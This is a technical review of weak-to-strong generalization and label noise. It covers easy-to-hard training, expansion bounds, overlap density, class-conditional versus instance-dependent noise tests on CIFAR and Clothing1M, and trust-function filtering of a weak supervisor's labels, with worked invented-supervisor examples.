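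Later studies differ on how well this works. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes some studies in which training on easy data was almost as good as training on hard data, and others in which the hardest examples brought the largest gains. It notes that many of these studies only split the data into easy and hard, or used simple tasks such as multiplying digits. The studies also differ in whether people or models determine the difficulty, so some of the disagreement may come from how they measured it.

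Even clear success in the easy-to-hard experiments would not show that a student can overcome wrong labels on hard items. The training items in these experiments differ from the test items, but every label is correct, which statisticians call covariate shift. The student has to extend what it learned to harder items, but nothing in its training contradicts the right answers there. By contrast, a supervisor that mislabels hard items gives the student evidence for the wrong answers. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear which of these two problems is closer to supervising superhuman models.

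The two invented supervisors show when discarding hard items helps. Discarding the hard questions leaves 500 labels from the patterned supervisor, all correct. If the student then gets every easy question right and a share $h$ of the hard ones, its accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5h$. Training on all 1,000 labels gave 75%, so discarding is better if $h$ is above 50%, the level of guessing. For the scattered supervisor, training on all the labels already gave 100%, so discarding half of them cannot improve on that.

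*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) presents easy-to-hard generalization as an option when supervision on the target task is poor but good labels exist for an easier dataset. Without such a dataset, a developer has to work out which items the supervisor can label reliably. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when they were around 70% to 80% accurate.

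*Trust Functions*, which selects labels using the supervisor's internal activations, gives a more detailed test on chess puzzles. The supervisor was a model with 0.6 billion parameters. About 95% of the labels that the filter kept were correct, and the puzzles they belonged to had lower ratings than a random sample. To check whether easier puzzles explained the filter's success, the team drew another training set with the same mix of ratings but chose the puzzles within each rating band at random. Accuracy on test puzzles was as follows:

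| Student (billions of parameters) | Random puzzles | Random puzzles, same ratings as the filter's | Puzzles chosen by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| 14 | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

For the smallest student, easier puzzles account for most of the gain. For the two largest, they made the results slightly worse, so the filter's advantage must come from something else. The experiment is only indirect evidence that the supervisor makes more errors on puzzles that are harder for humans. The team describes the labels in the matched set as about as accurate as those in the random set, which would be surprising if the supervisor did much better on easier puzzles. The error rate in each rating band would show whether it does.

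### When neighbours correct a wrong label

Whether errors on hard items do lasting damage also depends on how the correct labels around them are distributed. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive conditions for pseudolabel correction, in which a student gets the right answer despite a wrong label. They also study coverage expansion, in which a student does well on items that the supervisor did not label.

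The argument depends on neighbours, which are items that resemble each other, such as two paraphrases of the same text. Take all items with the same true answer, and call an item good if the supervisor labelled it correctly and bad otherwise. If the student answers a good item correctly and gives its neighbours the same answer, it also answers any bad neighbours correctly, because they have the same true answer. The student therefore corrects more of the supervisor's errors when more bad items have good neighbours.

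The formal condition is called expansion. It applies to every sufficiently large set $U$ of good items that the student could answer correctly and consistently with their neighbours. The share of bad items that neighbour $U$ must be greater than $c$ times the share of good items in $U$:

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid \text{bad}) > c \cdot P(U \mid \text{good})$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(U)$ is the set of neighbours of $U$. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer and doesn't disagree with the supervisor too often, its true error rate within the class satisfies

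$$\text{error against clean labels} \;\leq\; \text{error against the supervisor's labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate in that class, which must be below one half. With $c = 0$ the bound is trivial, because a student can only be wrong where it disagrees with the supervisor or where the supervisor is wrong. A larger $c$ makes the bound tighter.

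To apply this to the invented supervisors, we can treat two questions as neighbours if they have the same true answer and difficulty. We consider the 500 questions whose answer is No.

The scattered supervisor labels 400 of these correctly and 100 wrongly, with the errors spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Every set of good questions then neighbours at least as large a share of the bad ones, so $c$ can be arbitrarily close to 1. The student that gets everything right disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of questions, and the bound on its error is $0.2 + 0.2 \times (1 - 1.5) = 0.1$, half the supervisor's error rate. A tighter version of the theorem gives a bound of practically zero, and the student's actual error is zero.

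The patterned supervisor labels 300 of the 500 questions correctly, including all 250 easy ones, and its 200 errors are all on hard questions. The easy questions make up 83% of the correctly labelled ones and have no mislabelled neighbours, so $c = 0$. The student that learned the most common label in each group disagrees with the supervisor on 10% of the 500 questions. The bound on its error rate is therefore $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$, and it gets exactly half of the questions wrong. A student that couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones would treat all 500 as neighbours, so the condition would hold and it would correct all 200 errors.

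The correlation with difficulty can't distinguish supervisors in this respect. A third supervisor might make 100 errors on hard questions whose answer is Yes and 100 on hard questions whose answer is No. Its errors would also have a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty. But it is right on 150 questions and wrong on 100 in each hard group, so a student that learns the most common label in each group gets everything right, compared with 75% for the patterned supervisor's student. The expansion condition fails here too, because the easy questions still have no bad neighbours. So although the condition guarantees correction under the theorem's other assumptions, correction can happen without it.

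Lang and colleagues tested their theory on film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. It gave no label if they tied. The student was a linear classifier on the representations of a pretrained text model. Paraphrases of a review counted as its neighbours. The error rates below are the worst of five training runs.

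| Reviews the rule labelled | Estimated $c$ | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory distinguished the class in which the student corrected its supervisor from the one in which it did not. The evidence comes from only one dataset and a very crude supervisor. The team could also only approximate $c$ with a heuristic search, because finding the worst-expanding set exactly is intractable.

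The student also did well on reviews that contained neither word, or both equally often, with error rates of 16% and 29% for the two classes. This is coverage expansion, which resembles easy-to-hard generalization because the student must handle items missing from its training data. The theory requires these items to have neighbours among the labelled ones. In the invented example, if someone discards the hard questions, and easy and hard questions are never neighbours, the theorem gives no guarantee for the hard ones. The student would have to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

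### Items with both an easy and a hard pattern

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) look for items that connect easy items to hard ones. They assume that an item can contain an easy pattern, which both the weak supervisor and the stronger model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the stronger model can use. They call items with both patterns overlap points, and a dataset's overlap density is the share of such items in it.

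Suppose a supervisor checks mathematical solutions and can spot arithmetic slips but not faulty reasoning. It correctly rejects a solution that contains both. A student trained on this label can learn that faulty reasoning also leads to rejection. The student can then reject a solution with correct arithmetic but faulty reasoning, which the supervisor could not do reliably.

In this model, the supervisor has a low error rate $\varepsilon_1$ on items with an easy pattern and a much higher rate $\varepsilon_2$ on items without one. Its labels for items with only the hard pattern are too noisy to learn from, so the student learns the hard pattern only from overlap points, which contain both patterns. Adding more items of other kinds does not help the student learn it. Shin and colleagues adapt Lang and colleagues' theorem so that correctly labelled overlap points act as the good neighbours of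 wrongly labelled hard items.

Nobody can see directly which patterns an item contains, so the team estimates the overlap in two steps:

1. Sort the items by the supervisor's confidence and find the point where it drops. Items below that point count as having only the hard pattern.
2. Compare each remaining item's numerical representation with those of the hard items. Items that are very similar to at least one of them count as overlap points, and the others as having only the easy pattern.

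The team then built training sets with different shares of estimated overlap points. On 19 datasets, they used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, training only a linear classifier on top of the Llama model. The student generally improved as the overlap share rose. With few overlap points it could do worse than its supervisor, and with many it approached the accuracy of a student trained on clean labels. The comparison is complicated by the amount of data, because when a dataset has few overlap points, a training set with a high share of them is also small.

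A simulation avoids this estimation problem because the team generated the patterns itself. The team started with 100 items that had only the easy pattern and 100 that had only the hard one, then added overlap points five at a time. Most of the student's gain over its supervisor came on items with only the hard pattern, as the theory predicts. The student was at first worse than its supervisor on easy items because it had also trained on the noisy labels of the hard items.

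Shin and colleagues also used overlap density to choose between sources of unlabelled data. Their algorithm samples from each source, estimates its overlap density, and increasingly draws from the one that looks best while still checking the others. In a simulation with five sources, whose densities ranged from 0.05 to 0.8, it picked the best source more often over time, and students trained on the data it selected did better than those trained on random samples. The team does not expect this to work on every real dataset, since some contain few overlap points and the estimates can be noisy.

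The estimate relies on the supervisor being unsure about the items it can't handle. In the team's theoretical model, the supervisor assigns each answer a probability of exactly 50% on items with only the hard pattern. If the patterned supervisor is confident in its wrong answers, the first step will not count those items as hard, and the second may count some of them as overlap points. The student would then train on labels that teach it the supervisor's error.

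## Error rates by class or by individual item

Researchers who study label noise, meaning wrong labels in training data, usually group errors by true class rather than by difficulty. Error rates per class are easy to estimate from a small set of clean labels, and a developer who knows them can adjust training to compensate. But the adjustment assumes that all items in a class are equally likely to be mislabelled, and real labellers are often more likely to mislabel some items in a class than others.

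### Uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

The transition matrix gives the probability of each label for each true class. Its entry for true class $i$ and given label $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{label } j \mid \text{true class } i)$$

Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. Noise is uniform if every class has the same error rate. It is class-conditional if the rate can differ between classes but is the same for all items of a class. It is instance-dependent if items of the same class can have different rates, so the matrix becomes a function $T(x)$ of the item $x$. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect instance-dependent noise, which is that labellers are more likely to get hard, ambiguous or degraded items wrong.

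The two invented supervisors have these matrices:

| True answer | Scattered: labelled Yes | Scattered: labelled No | Patterned: labelled Yes | Patterned: labelled No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| No | 20% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The scattered supervisor's noise is uniform. The patterned supervisor's noise looks class-conditional in this table, but its 40% error rate on No questions is the average of 0% on easy ones and 80% on hard ones. The third supervisor from the discussion of neighbours makes 100 errors on hard Yes questions and 100 on hard No questions, and it has the same matrix as the scattered supervisor.

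### Correcting for the matrix

In *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, a survey, Li and Zhu (2024) describe how to use the matrix in training. The student predicts the probability of each true class. The developer multiplies these probabilities by the matrix, which gives the probability of each label the supervisor might have written, and compares the result with the label it did write:

$$L = -\log \sum_{i} T_{i\tilde{y}}\; p(\text{true class } i \mid x)$$

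Here $\tilde{y}$ is the given label. For a yes/no question, let $p$ be the student's probability that the true answer is Yes, $a$ the supervisor's error rate on Yes questions and $b$ its error rate on No questions. The student then fits the labels best when

$$(1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = \text{share of Yes labels}$$

Suppose a supervisor labels every Yes question correctly but gets 60% of the No questions wrong, whatever their difficulty. A student that learns the most common label would answer Yes to every No question. With the correction, the student solves $p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6$, where $p$ is its probability that the true answer is Yes. This gives $p = 0$, so it correctly answers No even though most labels for that class are wrong.

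This correction does not help the student of the patterned supervisor. The matrix gives $a = 0$ and $b = 0.4$, but 80% of the labels in the hard No group are Yes. Solving $p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.8$ gives $p = 2/3$, so the student still answers Yes to all 250 questions in that group. It still gets the other three groups right, so its accuracy stays at 75%.

The correction does make the student harder to mislead. With $b = 0.4$, it answers Yes only if more than 70% of a group's labels are Yes, instead of 50%. If the patterned supervisor had made 160 of its errors on hard No questions and 40 on easy ones, 64% of the hard group's labels would be Yes. A student without the correction would get the group wrong, while a corrected one would correctly answer No, with $p = 0.4$. A class-wide correction can therefore handle errors that are moderately concentrated.

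Using the true rate for the hard questions would solve the problem completely, since $p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8$ gives $p = 0$. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states that an item's two error rates must add up to less than 1 for labels to remain informative about it. On the hard questions they add up to 0.8. But the developer can find the 80% only with clean labels for hard questions. The abstract of *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, by Im and Grigas (2023), states that learning from noisy labels alone is impossible without clean data or strong assumptions, and that in the worst case the remaining error is proportional to the average noise rate. Someone who sees only the patterned supervisor's labels cannot rule out that the supervisor is perfect and the true answer to those 200 questions is Yes.

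Filtering out the wrong labels has a related weakness, which *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes. The correctly labelled items of a class are a fair sample of that class if the noise is class-conditional, but usually not if it is instance-dependent. With the patterned supervisor, a perfect filter would keep 250 easy and 50 hard questions from the No class, so the share of hard questions would fall from half to a sixth.

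### People relabelling small photographs

To find out what kind of label noise people produce, Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel two standard image sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, 2021). Each set has 50,000 training images, all 32 pixels wide. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower ones. The study treats the original labels as correct. Those labels come from search terms that students checked by hand.

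For CIFAR-10, each worker labelled ten images per task for $0.03, within two minutes. Three different workers labelled each image, out of 747 in total. For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, first choosing one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it, with an example picture for each class. The team rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern but did not use the clean labels to reject anyone, because it wanted to keep ordinary mistakes.

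The error rates in the resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, were as follows:

- About 17% to 18% for each of the three sets of individual CIFAR-10 labels.
- 9% for the majority vote of the three workers.
- 40% for a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one.
- 40% for CIFAR-100, or 26% if only the broad group counts.

Some of these errors are debatable. Workers often labelled a picture of a man holding a flatfish as "man", where the clean label is "flatfish".

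The transition matrices show that people mostly confuse similar classes. They confuse trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, and when they mislabel an animal, they usually label it as another animal. For a few CIFAR-100 classes, including pine tree, shrew and streetcar, the most common label is wrong.

The error rate also depends on who does the labelling. The team split the CIFAR-10 images randomly into ten batches. In one of the three label sets, 28% of the labels in the third batch were wrong, compared with 13% in the fifth. Because the split was random, the difference probably comes from the workers rather than the images. The team suspects that more people submitted careless answers in the third batch. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) discusses such sources of differing reliability as "weak teachers". A single transition matrix averages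 over differences between labellers, just as it does over easy and hard items.

### Testing whether errors depend on the image

Wei and colleagues tested whether the noise is class-conditional by comparing the human labels with artificial ones that are class-conditional by construction. For CIFAR-10 the test has five steps:

1. Train an image classifier on the clean labels and use it to turn every image into a list of numbers that represents its features.
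2. Divide the images of each true class into five clusters with similar features.
3. In each cluster, count how often workers gave each label. These shares form the cluster's transition vector.
4. Generate artificial labels from the overall transition matrix of the human labels, and compute the same vectors for them.
5. Measure the squared distance between the human and the artificial vector in each cluster. As a baseline, measure the distance between two artificial vectors from different clusterings.

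If people's errors depended only on the class, the human labels would be about as far from the artificial labels as the artificial labels are from each other. The team repeated the procedure ten times with slightly altered images and compared the two sets of distances with a t-test. The p-value was $1.8 \times 10^{-36}$ for CIFAR-10N and $5.2 \times 10^{-16}$ for CIFAR-100N, so the team rejected class-conditional noise for both. These p-values are probably too small, because all ten repetitions use the same human labels and so are not independent. The rejection is still plausible, and every CIFAR-10 class except automobile also had a p-value below 0.05 on its own.

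In CIFAR-100N, only about 50 of the 100 classes had p-values below 0.05. Wei and colleagues conclude that people's errors may be class-conditional for some classes. A p-value above 0.05 is weaker evidence than a rejection, because the test may have missed a real difference. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 images, so a cluster has only about 100 images with one label each, compared with about 1,000 images in a CIFAR-10 cluster. Testing 100 classes separately at the 5% level would also produce about five rejections by chance if all the noise were class-conditional.

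The test result also depends on how the clusters divide the questions. If they separate the easy questions from the hard ones, the patterned supervisor gives 0% Yes labels on the No questions in one cluster and 80% in the other, compared with 40% in both for the artificial labels. The squared distance is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$ in each cluster, while sampling error alone would produce about 0.004 between two artificial sets. If each cluster instead held equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the distance would be close to zero and the test would not detect the pattern.

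### Students of people and students of the matrix

Wei and colleagues then trained the same network on human labels and on artificial labels from the same matrix. The two sets had the same error rates and the same confusions between classes, but in the artificial set the choice of image was random. Treating the workers as supervisors, one can compute a PGR for each student:

| Label set | Supervisor accuracy | Student of human labels | Student of artificial labels | PGR, human | PGR, artificial |
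|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | −1.64 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 82.8% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 59.8% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 56.7% | −0.25 | −0.18 |

Training on clean labels gave ceilings of 92.9% for CIFAR-10 and 76.7% for CIFAR-100. The PGRs are rough because the supervisor's accuracy was measured on the training images and the student's on the test images. The majority vote is also so close to the ceiling that small changes in accuracy change its PGR a lot. Still, the second row clearly shows that supervisors with equal accuracy and equal transition matrices can produce students whose accuracy differs by 6 percentage points. The "worst" set is less realistic, since nobody could build it without the clean labels.

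On CIFAR-100 the difference was only 1.2 points. One possible reason is that a matrix with a hundred classes already captures most of what makes an image confusing, so knowing the individual image adds less. Having fewer images per class may also have hurt both students so much that the type of noise mattered less.

Correcting for the matrix helped little. On the worst CIFAR-10 label set, a correction that estimates the matrix raised accuracy by 2.1 points for human labels and 0.2 points for artificial ones, and the student trained on human labels remained 7 points behind the one trained on artificial labels. The artificial labels satisfy the correction's assumption, but about 60% of them are correct, so the right answer is already the most common label for a typical image and the correction adds little.

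Other methods did better than plain training. DivideMix, which trains two networks and picks out labels that are probably wrong, reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst human labels and 93.6% on the artificial ones. ELR did slightly better on the human labels than on the artificial ones. A large gap after plain training therefore doesn't mean the damage is permanent.

The networks also memorised human errors more easily than artificial ones, where memorising means predicting a class with more than 95% confidence. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people mislabelling misleading images, so that the wrong labels follow a pattern the network can learn.

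Chen and colleagues found something similar with errors from a network. They trained a network on clean labels, averaged its predictions throughout training, and flipped the labels of the items for which the average gave the highest probability to a wrong class. Students fitted these labels more easily than uniform noise at the same error rate, and their best test accuracy during training was much lower. Li and Zhu object that this method imitates the mistakes of networks rather than people. The same objection applies to using small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. In both experiments, though, errors that depended on the item did more harm than errors that didn't.

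### Agreement with labels the student has not seen

Chen and colleagues also tested for class-conditional noise without clustering the items. If errors depend only on the class, even a perfect classifier cannot predict which items of a class have wrong labels. The best it can do on new items is to give the most common label for each class. Its error against the supervisor's labels therefore cannot, on average, be lower than

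$$1 - \sum_{i} w_i \max_j T_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of items in class $i$. If a trained network gets well below this floor, the errors must depend on something other than the class.

The team applied this to Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping sites in 14 classes, whose labels come from keywords in the surrounding text. Using a subset with corrected labels, it estimated the floor at 38.2%. A network trained on half of the pictures disagreed with the labels on only 16.1% of the other half. The probability that the disagreement rate on $m$ new items falls at least $\varepsilon$ below the floor by chance is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For half a million pictures and a difference of 22.1 points, this is less than $10^{-21200}$. The calculation treats the estimated matrix as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger, but an estimation error of 22 points is very unlikely.

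If the correct label is the most common one in every class, the floor is the supervisor's error rate. The test is then whether student-supervisor agreement on new items is higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The patterned supervisor is 80% accurate, but its student agrees with it on 95% of questions. If the noise were class-conditional, the probability of agreement this high on 1,000 new questions would be less than $10^{-19}$.

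In Burns and colleagues' experiments, too, agreement was often higher than the small model's accuracy. In those cases, the small model's errors cannot have been class-conditional unless it was wrong on most items of one class. Researchers can run this test on most weak-to-strong experiments without collecting new data.

The test cannot confirm that noise is class-conditional. If the student is too weak to learn the error pattern, or if the pattern never makes the wrong label the most common one, agreement stays below the limit. For example, the third invented supervisor's student answers everything correctly, so it agrees with the supervisor only 80% of the time, which is the supervisor's accuracy.

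### Distinguishing uniform from class-conditional noise

In *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021) present a test of whether the two classes of a yes/no task have the same error rate. This matters because uniform noise below 50% does not bias training under mild conditions, whereas class-conditional noise generally does.

The test needs no clean labels. Instead, an expert supplies anchor points, which are items so ambiguous that the true answer is equally likely to be Yes or No. With error rates $a$ and $b$, the probability that the supervisor labels such an item Yes is

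$$\frac{1 - a + b}{2}$$

At anchor points, where the true answer is equally likely to be Yes or No, the supervisor's probability of answering Yes is one half if its error rates for the two classes are equal. The researcher fits a logistic regression to the supervisor's labels, uses it to estimate this probability, and tests whether the estimate differs from one half by more than chance would explain. In simulations, the test detected unequal rates more reliably with more training data, more anchor points and a larger difference between the rates. Anchor points that are only roughly ambiguous cause more false alarms, but adding more of them reduces the problem.

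The test can go wrong, however, when the logistic regression doesn't describe the data well, as Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2023) show in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood*. On artificial data whose classes no straight line could separate, the original test reported unequal error rates more often as the dataset grew, even when every label was correct. Their version, which fits a separate curve around each point, did not make this mistake.

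They also tried the test on data from a two-storey house, where a technician carried sensors from room to room and recorded his location. The task was to tell the two floors apart, and the stairs served as anchor points. The test found no unequal noise when the team left the stairs out of the training data. When the team assigned the stairs to one of the floors and included them in training, the test found unequal noise, probably because the labels for the stairs were questionable. The anchor points were the same both times, so the result can depend on whether the training data includes ambiguous items.

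Neither version detects errors that depend on the item. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest extending the test with anchor points at other probabilities, such as 0.2 or 0.7, but leave this to future work. The table shows what each test would find for the three invented supervisors, assuming plenty of data, clusters that separate easy from hard questions, and anchor points split evenly between easy and hard questions.

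| Test | Scattered supervisor | Patterned supervisor | Third supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: distance from class-conditional labels on the No questions | 0, not rejected | 0.32, rejected | 0.08, rejected |
| Chen and colleagues: student's disagreement, with a floor of 20% | 20%, not rejected | 5%, rejected | 20%, not rejected |
| Poyiadzi and colleagues: share of Yes labels at anchor points | 50%, not rejected | 70%, rejected | 50%, not rejected |

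The first two tests are for class-conditional noise, and the last is for uniform noise. Only the clustering test distinguishes the scattered supervisor from the third supervisor, and it needs clean labels for every item.

### Labels for text

Work on text has so far focused on error rates by class. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B label SemEval, a dataset about the relationships between words in a sentence. About half of the labels were wrong. They compared the transition matrix of Llama's labels with those of three kinds of artificial noise at a similar error rate. Llama's accuracy varied much more from class to class than it did under artificial noise, and its wrong labels reflected real relationships between the classes. Three language models had similar matrices.

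The team concludes that errors from language models depend more on context and resemble real-world noise. But it compares the matrices by eye, and no matrix can show whether errors within a class depend on the individual text. The models also share confusions, so combining several of them may not remove these shared errors.

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) examines the students instead. Text classifiers trained on a language model's labels failed systematically on rare classes in two of the datasets, and overall accuracy partly hid these failures. On a dataset of product descriptions, a student trained on labels from a small, 3-billion-parameter language model reached 66% accuracy, compared with 96% for a student trained on clean labels. These comparisons don't hold the number of errors fixed, so they can't separate the effect of the error pattern from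 that of the error rate.

*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) uses a design closer to the CIFAR experiments. GPT-4o-mini labelled items that have both text and links to other items, such as books in 12 categories. For each dataset, the benchmark sets the error rate of several kinds of artificial noise to match GPT-4o-mini's, which ranges from 25% to 58% across datasets.

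The clustering test would also work on text, with a language model's representations in place of the image classifier's. It would be especially useful for the yes/no tasks in weak-to-strong experiments, because a two-class transition matrix contains only two independent numbers, the error rates on Yes items and on No items. Almost all of a supervisor's error structure therefore lies within the classes, which the matrix doesn't measure.

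## Predicting a supervisor's errors from the input

An error predictor can help identify which of a supervisor's unchecked labels are wrong. The clustering test doesn't do this, though it can show that the errors depend on more than the class. To build a predictor, a developer takes a small set of items with clean labels, marks each of the supervisor's labels as right or wrong, and trains a model to predict that mark from the input. The model's score on held-out items measures how predictable the errors are. The developer can then use the model to flag probable errors among items without clean labels.

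### Two scores for an error predictor

The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen error as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct label, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a predictor is given which of the four groups each invented question belongs to. For the patterned supervisor, it assigns an error probability of 80% to the hard No questions and 0% to all others. Each of the 200 errors then ranks above 750 of the 800 correct labels and ties with the other 50, so the AUROC is $(750 + 25)/800 \approx 0.97$. For the scattered supervisor, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

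The second score is the share of the error indicator's entropy, or uncertainty, that the predictor removes. At an error rate $\varepsilon$ the entropy is

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

which is 0.72 bits for both supervisors. If the predictor gives item $i$ the error probability $q_i$, the remaining uncertainty is its average log loss on $n$ held-out items:

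$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[e_i\log_2 q_i + (1-e_i)\log_2(1-q_i)\right]$$

The predictor removes a share $1 - L/H(\varepsilon)$ of the uncertainty about the supervisor's errors. For the patterned supervisor, errors remain uncertain only on the hard No questions, so $L = 0.25 \times 0.72 = 0.18$ bits. The predictor removes 0.54 of the 0.72 bits, or 75%. For the scattered supervisor, it removes nothing.

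The AUROC depends only on how the predictor ranks the questions, while the entropy score also depends on the probabilities it assigns. If the predictor gave the hard No questions 99% and all others 1%, its AUROC would still be 0.97, but it would remove only 52% of the entropy.

Both scores also depend on what the predictor knows about each question:

| Predictor knows | Scattered: AUROC | Scattered: bits removed | Patterned: AUROC | Patterned: bits removed |
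|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.50 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Difficulty and the supervisor's label | 0.50 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Difficulty and the true answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Difficulty, the true answer and the supervisor's label | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |

The last row is trivial because anyone who knows both answers can see whether they differ. A predictor that sees the supervisor's label and can do the task itself can likewise compare the label with its own answer, so it will score well even if the errors have no pattern. To measure error structure, a researcher should therefore hide the label from the predictor.

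### The score depends on the predictor

The entropy score is a form of predictive V-information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced, where V is the set of models the predictor may use. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) use it in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* to measure how difficult a dataset is for a given model. They fine-tune one copy of the model with the inputs and another with empty inputs, then subtract the first copy's held-out log loss from the second's. Replacing the label with the error indicator gives the entropy score.

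They use encryption to show why the set of models matters. Encrypting a text removes no information about its sentiment, but a model that cannot decrypt the text can no longer use that information. Similarly, a score near zero can mean that the supervisor's errors are random or that the predictor is too weak to find their pattern.

A low estimate of usable information can mean that the predictor has overfitted. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for ten passes over a set of sentence pairs, usable information was lowest at the end, although test accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had begun assigning lower probability to the right answers before they started getting them wrong.

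AUROC estimates are noisy on small held-out sets. With 100 items and 20 errors, the AUROC of a predictor that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.07, so a score of 0.6 is only weak evidence that the errors can be predicted. With 1,000 items and 200 errors, the standard error is about 0.02.

There is some evidence that people's errors are predictable in this sense. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes an algorithm that predicts whether a chess player will blunder. It reached almost its full performance using only the position's "blunder potential", a number computed from a database of solved positions. When the researchers held the position fixed, the player's skill and the time available still helped to predict blunders. A predictor that uses only the input would miss these effects.

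### Three questions about predictability

It is easy to confuse three questions here:

1. Do the errors depend on the input at all? The tests for class-conditional noise address part of this.
2. Can a particular predictor find the pattern with the clean labels available?
3. Does a student absorb the pattern from the supervisor's labels alone? Student-supervisor agreement helps to answer this.

If a predictor finds a real pattern in the errors or a student absorbs one, the errors must depend on the input. But a predictor can find a pattern that the student does not absorb. The third invented supervisor makes all its errors on hard questions but splits them between Yes and No. A predictor given each question's difficulty predicts these errors with an AUROC of 0.81, yet the student still answers every question correctly. When clean labels are scarce, a student can also absorb a pattern that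 the predictor misses. With 20 clean labels, a predictor would have about five hard No questions to learn from, while the student trains on all 250.

A developer without clean labels could train a model on the supervisor's labels and look for labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabelled items in standard datasets with a similar method. The method would work on the scattered supervisor, since each wrong label has a probability of only 20% within its group. For the patterned supervisor, the 200 wrong labels on hard No questions have a probability of 80% and the 50 correct ones have 20%, so the method would flag the correct labels.

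If the AUROC is high, training on all the labels is risky because a student may learn the same pattern that the predictor found. But the developer can use the predictor to remove or correct many of the errors. If the predictor is good, a low AUROC means that filtering by input will not help and is less likely to be needed.

### Trust functions

*Trust Functions* tests this approach to filtering with language models. A trust function estimates how likely a supervisor's label is to be correct. The team's version works as follows:

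1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset with clean labels, and the team marks each answer as right or wrong.
2. For each answer, the team records the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token it wrote.
3. A small neural network learns to predict from these activations whether the answer is right.
4. The supervisor answers new questions without clean labels, the network scores the answers, and the student trains on those with the highest scores.

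The team tried this on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. For multiple choice, the network learned from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and then scored answers to five other question sets. For mathematics, it learned from the MATH dataset and scored answers to the harder Omni-MATH problems. The team tested the students on AIME, a school mathematics competition. For chess, the training and target puzzles came from the same collection.

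The network's AUROC was 0.92 for multiple choice, 0.83 for Omni-MATH and 0.91 for chess. The team then compared students trained on equal numbers of labels, chosen in different ways. The table shows test accuracy for some of them:

| Task and student | Supervisor | Random labels | Labels the supervisor was most confident in | Trust function | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
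| Multiple choice, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

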